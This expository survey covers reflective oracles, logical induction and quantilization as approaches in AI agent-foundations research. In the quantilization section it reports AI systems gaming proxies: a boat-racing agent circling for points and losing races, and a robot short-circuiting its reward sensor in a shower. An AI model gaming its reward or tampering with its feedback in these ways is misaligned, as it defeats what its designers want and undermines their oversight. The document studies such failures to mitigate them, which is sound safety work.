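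Jan Leike, then at the Australian National University, had written several papers with Hutter on AIXI and related topics. With Taylor and Fallenstein, he used the oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable one and the best responses to priors over the class. An ordinary program has difficulty computing these best responses when two actions are equally good, because it can estimate their values ever more precisely without ever establishing that they're equal. A program with the oracle can query it about which action is better, and if they're equally good, either answer gives a best response.

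Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the correct value, even if nobody can tell how close the current guess is. For example, one can guess that a given program will never stop, and change the guess if it does. If the program never stops, the guess is correct from the start, but one may never know that it is final.

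Their program builds the oracle in stages. At stage k it has a table of answers to the first k questions, each a probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and checks that no answer breaks a rule. If the table passes, the program extends it to the next question. If no extension passes, it goes back and tries another table. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, and because a reflective oracle exists, some series of tables passes every check. The search therefore settles on such a series, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle.

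A grain of truth isn't enough if the players also have to learn the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues imagine two players who don't know that they're playing Matching Pennies. Row repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while Column always plays heads, so Row wins two thirds of the rounds. Column could do better by switching to tails, tails, heads. But if each player starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring a reward of 0 forever, Column never experiments and so never learns that it was wrong.

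Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, makes the players explore. A player picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is within ε of its best response approaches 1, for every ε greater than 0. This holds in any computable game, whether or not it repeats, and the strategies are limit-computable. The proofs for several players are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

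### What was still missing in 2016

In 2016, Leike and colleagues also wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applied to Bayesian players in their class, without Thompson sampling. Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor disagreed in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They wrote that the 2016 paper "did not fully correctly formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem". The paper didn't prove that the theorem's conditions hold or construct the class of strategies those conditions require. It also incorrectly claimed that all players must know that the others are Bayesian.

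To close the gap, Wyeth and colleagues needed a single strategy that represents a player's uncertainty about all the strategies in the class and still belongs to the class. Averaging the strategies by their prior weights may leave some probability unassigned, because the weights that AIXI uses may add up to less than 1. They therefore wrote a program that uses its own code to query the oracle about its own predictions, as if the oracle had already filled in the missing probability. The program never has to run itself, so it avoids an endless loop.

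Bayesian players who use this strategy as their belief about each opponent eventually play close to an ε-Nash equilibrium in any known, computable repeated game. In Matching Pennies, players who care little about future rounds end up playing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a Bayesian player always has a best response that doesn't randomize.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out because the class lacks the third of his four properties. If all the programs are numbered, a strategy can use the oracle in round t to find what program t would do, and then do the opposite. Every deterministic program disagrees with this strategy in at least one round, so the class doesn't contain the deterministic stand-in for it that the third property requires.

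Foster and Young's argument requires payoffs that can change by arbitrary real numbers, which the class doesn't allow. The oracle also sets the missing probabilities for programs that never stop, so it can shift a player's beliefs enough to make the values of heads and tails exactly equal.

Two newcomers did this work with two researchers who had co-written the 2016 paper. The newcomers were Wyeth, at the University of Waterloo, and Hutter, at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. The other two were Leike, by then at Anthropic, and Taylor, by then at a group called Median. Taylor had also helped invent reflective oracles.

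### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and colleagues also used the oracle to answer a question about Self-AIXI, an agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023. AIXI plans its future actions. Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own strategy, so it predicts its later actions from its past ones and plans only its next action. Engineers use a similar shortcut when they train a model to imitate the results of a search that takes a lot of computation, then use the model to guide further searches.

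Catt and colleagues had assumed that Self-AIXI's real strategy is among those it considers possible, but they hadn't found a set of strategies for which this is true. The strategies that can consult a reflective oracle form such a set. The proof that Self-AIXI comes to act like AIXI also relied on a technical assumption about how much the agent loses by departing from its usual behaviour. Wyeth and colleagues did not change this assumption, and Meulemans and colleagues later showed that it fails for the kind of prior that AIXI uses.

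Twelve members of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, some of whom also held university posts, wrote *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* with Hutter. None of them wrote the 2015 paper on reflective oracles, which they call a "landmark mathematical construction". They wanted a theory of agents that learn among other learning agents and treat themselves as part of the world. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents, so it cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

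The theorems about what these agents eventually do assume a grain of truth, which must now also cover the agent's own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this condition in two ways. The first extends the reflective-oracle results of 2015, 2016 and 2025 to their agents, an extension they describe as minimal. The second uses a new oracle they introduce, the reflective universal inductor, which answers questions about a single predictor, a weighted average over all programs that can consult the same oracle. They prove that such an oracle exists and compare it with the older one as follows.

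| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions concern | the output of any program | the predictions of one weighted average over programs |
| Programs that get stuck | the oracle fills in the missing probability as it likes | the missing probability counts for nothing |
| Priors | agents may have different ones | all agents have the same one |
| Planning | any distance ahead | a limited number of steps ahead |

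The new oracle removes the arbitrary filling-in, though Meulemans and colleagues concede that this matters little if the goal is only to predict computable worlds. To remove the filling-in, they give up different priors and unlimited planning. They present the two oracles as alternatives and leave combining their advantages to others.

This is a clear case of outside researchers extending a result. Meulemans and colleagues used the 2015 definition of reflective oracles, proved new theorems with it, and then designed an alternative that also solves the grain of truth problem but has different drawbacks. They could compare the two because the problem specifies what a solution has to do.

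### Unlimited computation and a shared oracle

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied a simpler way to make AIXI part of its world, in which it predicts its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They proved that such an agent can fail to learn even a world that only repeats each action back to it, if someone chooses the actions to mislead it. Rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to 1 solves the problem for every deterministic world. Wyeth and Hutter left open whether the agent would fail in practice, since it might never choose the misleading actions itself.

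They called reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" alternative because its own behaviour is among its hypotheses. Its main limitation, which they consider serious, is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it's unclear, for example, how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

They reply that a program can approximate a limit-computable oracle, can be stopped at any time, and gives better answers if it runs long enough. This is an advantage over exact AIXI, which may not be computable even in this weak sense, but it only makes approximation possible in principle. The 2016 search works through enormous numbers of tables and does not indicate when its answers are good enough to use. Leike and colleagues called their solution purely theoretical.

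All the players must also use the same oracle, which is a further difficulty because there are many reflective oracles and they can lead to different equilibria. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is more natural for Self-AIXI, where one agent uses the oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings.

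### Nine years between papers

MIRI researchers introduced reflective oracles and applied them to AIXI in 2015, and the paper and thesis on the grain of truth followed in 2016. The next theorems came in 2025, first in the work on Self-AIXI and the grain of truth, then in the Google paper. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses the same definition, including how the oracle fills in missing probabilities, to study prediction by a weighted average over all programs.

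Wyeth and colleagues mention no work between the 2016 paper and their own in their history of the problem. Meulemans and colleagues likewise cite nothing between 2016 and 2025 in their list of the reflective oracle work they extend. Such lists can leave out minor papers and informal posts, but they would probably include a major theorem from those years. Researchers therefore seem to have taken up reflective oracles late rather than continuously. The new work began somewhat before 2025, since Wyeth had a grant for it from September 2023 and the paper's title page is dated September 2024.

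Hutter was involved in much of the work in this second period. He had listed the grain of truth problem in 2009, and he co-wrote the paper with Wyeth, the one with Wyeth, Leike and Taylor, and the Google paper. The recent users are therefore less independent of one another than a reader might assume from their number. But Hutter came to reflective oracles from his own theory of AIXI, which already had a use for them, and he brought in a large group that had not helped invent them.

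## How does logical induction work, and what would a small extension of it require?

An agent with a reflective oracle gets an immediate answer about a program that might take a trillion years to run, but a real reasoner has to wait for the program to finish and may have to act before then. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help such a reasoner because it assumes certainty about every logical truth, which philosophers call logical omniscience.

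I. J. Good pointed out the problem in 1950, and others proposed fixes over the following decades. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that nobody clearly knew what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers listed seventeen properties that a good reasoner should have. For example, a good reasoner should assign a probability of about 10% to some remote digit of π being a 7, and shouldn't be certain of anything without a proof.

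No method can have all seventeen properties. If a program can carry out the method and the probabilities it assigns become logically consistent in the limit, those probabilities can't also approach 1 for every general law about numbers that holds in each particular case. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their method so that a program can carry it out and no efficient betting strategy can keep winning money from it. They proved that ten of the other properties follow from these two.

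### Beliefs as prices

A well-known argument for the laws of probability is that if someone's odds break those laws, a bookmaker can offer them a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses them money whatever happens. The philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that this sets an impossible standard for logical facts. A bookmaker who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can win money from anyone who hasn't.

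Garrabrant and colleagues therefore considered only bookmakers with limited computing time. Their definition has four parts:

- **A market.** On each day n, every sentence has a price between 0 and 1 dollar. A share in a sentence is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75%.
- **A slow process that proves theorems.** On day n, it might list every theorem of Peano Arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
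- **Efficient traders.** A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. It is efficient if the time it needs on day n is at most a polynomial in n.
- **Exploitation.** A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within some fixed limit while its possible gains have no limit.

A market that no efficient trader can exploit is a logical inductor.

The word "possible" needs a definition, because a trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues count a way of labelling sentences true or false as possible on day n if it respects "and", "or" and "not" and labels every theorem proved by that day as true. Each possible labelling W gives the trader a net worth on day n, V(n, W). The trader exploits the market if, across all days and all labellings possible on each day, V(n, W) has a lower bound but no upper bound.

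By this definition, a trader can make money from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the process proves "φ or ψ" but never proves either part. A trader who buys ten shares of φ at 0.20 and ten of ψ at 0.30 pays 5 dollars. At least one of the two sentences is true under every remaining labelling, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars.

### A trader that waits for proofs

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano Arithmetic can't prove this in general. Each sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and Peano Arithmetic can prove it by running the program on n, but this takes longer and longer as n grows.

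Suppose the market keeps pricing new sentences of this kind at 0.60. A trader buys one share in a sentence, waits until the process proves it, collects 1 dollar, and only then buys a share in a new sentence.

| Purchase | Worst case while waiting | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| 2nd | −0.20 | +0.80 |
| 3rd | +0.20 | +1.20 |
| 10th | +3.00 | +4.00 |

The trader never risks more than $0.60, but it gains $0.40 with every proof. It therefore exploits the market, so this market isn't a logical inductor. The trader has to wait for each proof before buying again, because if it bought a share every day, it could hold shares in a hundred unproved sentences at once and risk $60, then $600, with no limit.

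At a price of 0.99, the gain is only 0.01 per proof, but it still adds up without limit. In a logical inductor, the price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 1 as n grows, even if its proof will take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, started trusting new ones before anyone had proved them.

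Many of the paper's other proofs work in the same way. They assume that the prices lack some desirable property and describe a trader that would profit from this:

- If a price swung forever between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. So every price settles down.
- The three claims "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" might have prices that add up to 1.10. A trader could sell one share of each for 1.10 and later owe exactly 1 dollar. So the prices learn to add up to 1, even while nobody knows which claim is true.
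- If the price of a sentence that nobody can prove or refute fell towards 0, a trader could spend 0.50 on a share when the price dropped below one half, 0.25 when it dropped below one quarter, and so on. It would spend at most 1 dollar and collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth a dollar. So the price stays above some positive number.

### How the algorithm sets prices

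These traders show what a logical inductor's prices must be like if one exists, but a sentence about its own price might seem to make one impossible. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 0.50. If the price is below 0.50, χ is true and traders should buy. If it is 0.50 or more, χ is false and they should sell. A trader that switches from buying to selling at exactly 0.50 would therefore profit at any price.

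Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring a trader's orders to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51 must therefore make no trade at some price in between. The trader in the table needs a small correction for the same reason. It can't buy a whole share at 0.60 and nothing at 0.601, so it has to reduce its order gradually as the price rises.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, restate the whole algorithm in about two pages. In outline, it does the following each day:

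1. It adds one more trader from a list of all efficient traders. Each trader gets a starting budget, and the budgets add up to a finite sum, as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on do.
2. It cancels any order that could put a trader into debt under some labelling that is still possible.
3. It adds the remaining orders together, as if they came from one large trader.
4. It searches through fractions until it finds prices at which this pooled trader wants to buy and sell almost nothing. Such prices exist by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which applies because the orders are continuous.

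If one trader could exploit these prices, its gains would grow without limit while the others could lose only their budgets, so the pooled trader could exploit the prices too. But the pooled trader hardly trades, so it can't make unlimited gains. Therefore no trader in the list exploits the market.

### Guarantees without a date

The prices of a logical inductor are well calibrated in the long run. If infinitely many sentences in an easily generated sequence have prices close to 0.80 when their turn comes, and the proportion of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%.

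The condition about settling down is necessary. Suppose a sequence is divided into blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each block are all true or all false, depending on whether some unpredictable digit of π is even. A price of 0.50 is right for every block, but a reasoner that used it would look badly calibrated after a block of a billion true sentences, and badly calibrated in the other direction after the next false block.

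A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own prices and expects its later prices to be better than its present ones. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that relies only on proofs from having this form of self-trust. A logical inductor can have it because it uses probabilities, so it doesn't have to be certain that it is right.

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to 0 on the 23rd day, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The same is true of any finite number of days, so the criterion by itself doesn't guarantee good prices on any particular day, however far in the future.

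Learning could be slow because the algorithm gives later traders much smaller budgets. If the budgets are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the thousandth trader starts with 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ of a dollar. If it spends all its money on shares at 0.60, its money grows by two thirds with each proof. It then needs about 1,357 successful purchases in a row to reach a dollar and compete with the rest of the pool, and each proof may take longer than the last.

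The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggested improving the theory of logical inductors by adding an upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and a useful estimate of how much computation a task will take. It noted that the theory lacked both.

### The paper as a model for other work

To write a paper modelled on *Logical Induction*, a newcomer needs to know how formal arithmetic describes computations, how to work with polynomial time bounds, and how to reason about limits of sequences. The theorems that compare logical inductors with ideal predictors also use algorithmic information theory. Few people study all of these subjects, although each has good textbooks.

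The length of "Logical Induction" is less of an obstacle than it seems. A reader can use the criterion without following the algorithm, which takes about nine pages. Nearly thirty pages state properties of logical inductors, and about fifty pages of appendix prove them. The main text also gives separate proofs of five of the theorems, so a reader can learn the proof method from a simple case.

But newcomers have less to add because many of the results follow from a few general theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues proved several theorems about weighted sums of sentences and derived many of the simpler properties from them. The result about sequences of theorems is one of seven that together take up only two pages of the appendix. Calibration is likewise a special case of a broader theorem that no efficient method can find a predictable bias in the prices if the relevant frequencies converge.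 Someone who thought of a new pattern for a logical inductor to learn might work on it for a month before finding a two-line proof from one of the general theorems.

Garrabrant and colleagues presented a fifteen-page version of the paper at TARK 2017, a conference on rationality and knowledge. It reached researchers who already cared about logical omniscience, but it leaves the construction and full proofs to the long paper, so it could interest readers in the problem without teaching them how to solve a similar one.

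### Which parts a newcomer could change

Several parts of the original can be changed without altering the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their theory doesn't depend on polynomial time. Allowing traders only about n² steps on day n would give a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. They call their language for trading strategies somewhat arbitrary, since it only has to be continuous, compact and expressive enough to detect mistakes in the prices. They also mention adding a random bit to the market each day, but leave that for other work.

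These look like good starting points for incremental papers, though a different time limit would mostly produce the same theorems about a different class of traders. It would be much more interesting with a bound on how quickly the prices improve, which the original proofs don't provide. The random market has a clearer purpose, because random choices would help an agent that used the prices to make decisions.

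### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) explain that the obvious way to make it choose, calculating expected utilities from those probabilities, fails because of counterfactuals. These are claims about what would happen if the agent did something it won't do. They credit Garrabrant with pointing this out in 2017. Suppose the probabilities wrongly imply that taking a ten-dollar bill would end badly. The agent never takes the bill, so it never discovers the error.

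Acting at random now and then would test every option, but Oesterheld and colleagues didn't want to require rational agents to randomize. They replaced the market instead. Their agent faces a series of decisions, and each time it chooses an option and estimates the reward. Its advisers are all the efficient programs of some class, which they call hypotheses. Each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

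1. In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice often enough to justify ignoring it. The total reward from those tests, minus the total promised, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent ignores the hypothesis.

In one example, an agent chooses between a certain 0.5 and an option that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 0.5 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths would know its own choice and would therefore prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that instead meets the two conditions can settle on the certain 0.5. One hypothesis always recommends the certain 0.5 and promises exactly 0.5. That promise always holds, so by the second condition the agent's estimates can be below 0.5 only finitely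 often. By the first condition, the agent must then earn at least 0.5 on average, which requires taking the certain 0.5 almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses before each decision. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays the reward it promised and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so one that promises too much soon runs out of money. Each also gets a small allowance so that it can bid again. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n·i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, but the allowances in round n add up to only about 1.64/n, so the agent's estimates can't stay too high on average.

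These agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the present round. More generally, two of them can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both players more than they could guarantee for themselves. The theorem shows only that such agents exist, and others that meet the same conditions end up close to mutual defection.

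Demski was at MIRI when he worked on this paper with Oesterheld and Conitzer, who were at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes up twenty pages, including appendices, in the proceedings of the same conference series that published the short version of *Logical Induction*. A successor can therefore be fairly short, but this one leaves out logical sentences, the proof process and the fixed-point theorem.

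It also shows that an agent that considers every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit generally can't stay within that limit itself, but needs only slightly more time per decision. Oesterheld and colleagues don't say how many decisions the agent needs to make before it chooses well. They ask whether one could strengthen their conditions so that the agent's estimates respect logical relationships, as a logical inductor's prices do.

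### Betting on sentences that nobody can check

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, both at the University of Warwick, kept more of the original. They call logical induction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty but object that its prices depend on a particular formal theory. The market provides no reason to trust that theory. It also doesn't use the relationship between the claim that a particular number has a property and the claim that some number has it.

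They wanted a market that pays out according to truth rather than proof, which is difficult for sentences that nobody can check directly. For example, the sentence "some number x is at least as large as every number y" is false, but it looks true to someone who checks only the numbers up to a million, because x = 1,000,000 works. The same happens with any other limit.

Their solution adapts a game that the logician Jaakko Hintikka used to explain the meaning of such sentences. A Verifier names finitely many candidates for x, perhaps just the number 1,000,000. A Falsifier then names finitely many values of y, such as 1,000,001. Anyone can then check the remaining claim by calculation, and in this example the Falsifier wins. A share in the sentence gives its owner the right to play the game as Verifier.

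The price of a share is what traders would pay to play the game. That amount depends on whether a program can find good moves as well as on whether the sentence is true, so Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh drop the usual interpretation of the price as the probability that the sentence is true. They connect this to constructivism, a position in the philosophy of mathematics.

| Part of logical induction | Oesterheld and colleagues | Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh |
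|---|---|---|
| Efficient programs compete with limited money | kept | kept |
| Prices on logical sentences | replaced by estimates of reward | kept |
| Payment when a sentence is proved | replaced by the rewards of actions | replaced by a game |
| Prices that balance a pool of traders | replaced by an auction | kept, with orders for each sentence based on its own price |

The Warwick paper is an outside extension because neither author worked on *Logical Induction* and it constructs a new market from parts of the original one. But it presents its market as an alternative to logical induction rather than proving more about logical inductors. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, from 2026, cites *Logical Induction* but builds on reflective oracles.

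### Was the problem closed, or was the rest too hard?

Garrabrant and colleagues may have had few successors because their work was so thorough. They stated a criterion, proved that an algorithm meets it, and derived most of the properties that earlier writers had asked for. One of the five remaining properties is incompatible with those they achieved. They also proved general versions of their theorems, which others might otherwise have published as small papers.

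This explains why few people add properties to the list, but not why few people use the result for something else. Economists have used Nash's theorem for decades without having to improve it. A general theory of reasoning with limited time should have many uses too, if it can make predictions about any particular reasoner.

The other explanation is that the remaining problems were important but too hard for a short paper. Besides the property that their algorithm can't have, Garrabrant and colleagues named two others that it lacks. It is far too slow to use, and it can't decide which questions are worth thinking about. They also left unclear whether it gives sensible answers to questions like "what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false?", and whether it can treat old observations as support for a new theory, as physicists did when general relativity explained a long-known oddity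 in Mercury's orbit. They called their solution partial for reasons like these.

Philosophers of probability are still working on a closely related problem. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, looked for computable probabilities over the sentences of arithmetic. They proved that if every provable sentence must have probability 1, a program can approach the probabilities in the limit but can't compute them. They consider this "wholly unsatisfying" because nobody can tell how close the program's current answer is. They end by asking for a computable function that learns logical facts in some sense.

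A logical inductor is a candidate solution to the problem, since its prices on any given day are computable and improve as the deductive process proves more theorems. Mercier and colleagues, working on the problem ten years later, don't treat it as solved and don't cite the logical induction paper. Their complaint about speed could also apply to a logical inductor, because its limiting prices come without a rate of convergence.

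The second explanation therefore accounts for more of the evidence, although a few papers can't settle the matter. Both successors went straight to something the original couldn't do, and both had to change the criterion to do it. The first explanation helps explain why they couldn't approach these problems in small steps. Researchers who study programs with limited proof search can try to lower an exponent or settle one more pair of programs, but in logical induction the easy theorems are already in the appendix, and there is no existing bound on speed to improve.

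A newcomer could try to build a small extension. The simplest might be a market with a few named traders and a very weak proof system. The newcomer could then count the days until the price of each new theorem stays above 0.90. Levine, who presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty, suggests an experiment of about this size for FairBot.

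## What does quantilization guarantee, and how did it enter reinforcement learning?

Quantilization limits the harm from maximizing an imperfect measure. It needs far less mathematics than logical induction, and its main guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) mentions an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets, and lost every race. The points were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. According to Goodhart's law, most measures of success stop being good measures once someone uses them as targets.

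*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a language model has three possible answers to a prompt. An automatic score depends partly on an answer's true quality and partly on a feature unrelated to quality.

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

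Across the answers the model normally gives, score and quality have a correlation of about 0.88. But answer C has the highest score and the lowest quality, so a system that always picks the highest-scoring answer lowers average quality from 0.743 to 0.4.

### Sampling from the top fraction

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action the probability that a trusted source, such as a person, would take it. It ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability. If the last action kept would push the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.

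With q = 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it turns into a maximizer that chooses among the actions the base distribution allows. Here is what happens in the example:

| q | Chance of answer C | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.880 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.800 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0.630 | 0.650 |
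| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The guarantee follows from how the quantilizer assigns probabilities. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action entirely above the cutoff gets D(a)/q, because the quantilizer scales up the top group until its probabilities add up to 1. An action at the cutoff gets at most that much, and one below it gets nothing. So for every action,

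Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm an action does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and summing over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. This holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are harmful. For example, if a person would take some disastrous action with probability 1 in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 takes it with probability at most 1 in 1,000.

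The quantilizer also achieves the highest expected score of any policy guaranteed to keep expected harm within 1/q times the base level, whichever actions turn out to be harmful. All the harm could come from any single action, so no action may have a probability above D(a)/q. The expected score is highest under these limits when the best action gets as much probability as its limit allows, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability. A designer who knows more about which actions are harmful can get a higher expected score under the same harm limit.

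### What the proxy leaves out

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when this guarantee is useful. He split true performance into the proxy and a hidden part that the designer left out. He assumed that human demonstrators, who supply the base distribution, lose at most k on average through the hidden part. If the hidden part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

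Suppose the demonstrators' proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k is 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 100 − 50q, so the quantilizer guarantees 100 − 50q − 1/q. Imitation (q = 1) guarantees 49. The guarantee is highest, at about 86, when q is about 0.14, and falls to −0.5 when q is 0.01.

Carey also asked what happens if the proxy leaves out benefits as well as harms:

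| What the proxy may leave out | Method with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| unlimited harms, but only limited benefits | quantilization |
| limited harms, unlimited benefits | maximizing the proxy, or imitating the demonstrators |
| unlimited harms and unlimited benefits | imitating the demonstrators |

The last row is a serious restriction. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden cost of 1,000, perhaps because small acts have large, unpredictable consequences. A person who acts normally breaks even on average. But the 1% of actions that score highest on the proxy might all come from the costly half, so a quantilizer could lose 1,000 every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, said she had already identified this weakness.

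### Objections

Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. MIRI suggested weighting actions by how likely a person is to take them, but a learned model that predicts the person almost perfectly may give nearly all the probability to one action, which leaves the quantilizer nothing to choose between. If the model predicts badly, the distribution contains its mistakes, which nobody has reason to trust. Carey avoided these problems by using recordings of people, who vary in what they do. But selecting only the top fraction leaves few recordings. One of his datasets has 380, so its top 1% contains fewer than four.

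Demski and Garrabrant also worry that lowering q will seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the table for the example with three answers, the average score keeps rising as q falls, while quality peaks at q = 0.51 and then collapses. Carey's formula for the best q requires knowing k, but k measures the harms that the designer forgot to include.

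Quantilizing a series of decisions separately is more dangerous than quantilizing a single decision. An agent that quantilizes three decisions, each with q = 1/100, can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it is under the base distribution. In one of Taylor's examples, a program buys or sells one share every minute, and its base distribution is a fair coin. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the result as a program. Even with q = 1/2, the agent could choose every trade and so write any program of that length.

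Quantilizing whole plans instead of single actions restores the factor of 1/q, but then the agent has to rank every possible plan. In *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate of MIRI, found a method that needs less computation. She assumed that the hidden harm is a penalty that adds up from step to step. In a world with finitely many states, an algorithm can then find the best cautious strategy in polynomial time. The assumption excludes cases like the million trades, where each trade is harmless and only the combination does damage.

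Demski and Garrabrant's remaining objection is that quantilizers probably don't tile, since a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that also quantilize. MIRI had answered a narrower version of this objection, which was that an agent seeking only good-enough results might build a maximizer to get them. If a person would build a maximizer with probability one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 1/100 does so with probability at most one in 10,000. This bound is reassuring only if the people the quantilizer imitates rarely build maximizers.

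### Corrupted rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect numerical rewards. Everitt and colleagues, at the Australian National University and DeepMind, studied agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

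No agent can handle every kind of reward corruption, because any rewards it sees are equally consistent with a world in which good and bad are reversed and the sensor reverses them back. Everitt and colleagues therefore assumed that only a small share of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. The last assumption means that, for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ.

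Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best δ is about 0.968, and at least 3.2% of states reach it. The agent therefore picks a corrupt state with a probability of at most 3.2%, and otherwise gets a true reward of at least 0.968. Its average true reward is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes either observed reward or its best estimate of the true reward can end up with almost no true reward.

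Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles with a reward of 0.1. They compared quantilizing agents with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, and ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. The table gives the average true reward. The last row is what an agent would get by choosing with equal probability among the tiles that reach the threshold.

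| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with softer choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Fair choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Quantilizing did best in every column, though its results varied a lot between runs because a run that picked the corrupt tile earned almost nothing. All three thresholds leave the same tiles to choose from, so they should give similar results, and they do with two or four goal tiles. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds did far worse than a uniformly random choice among those tiles would, and the definition of the agent doesn't explain why.

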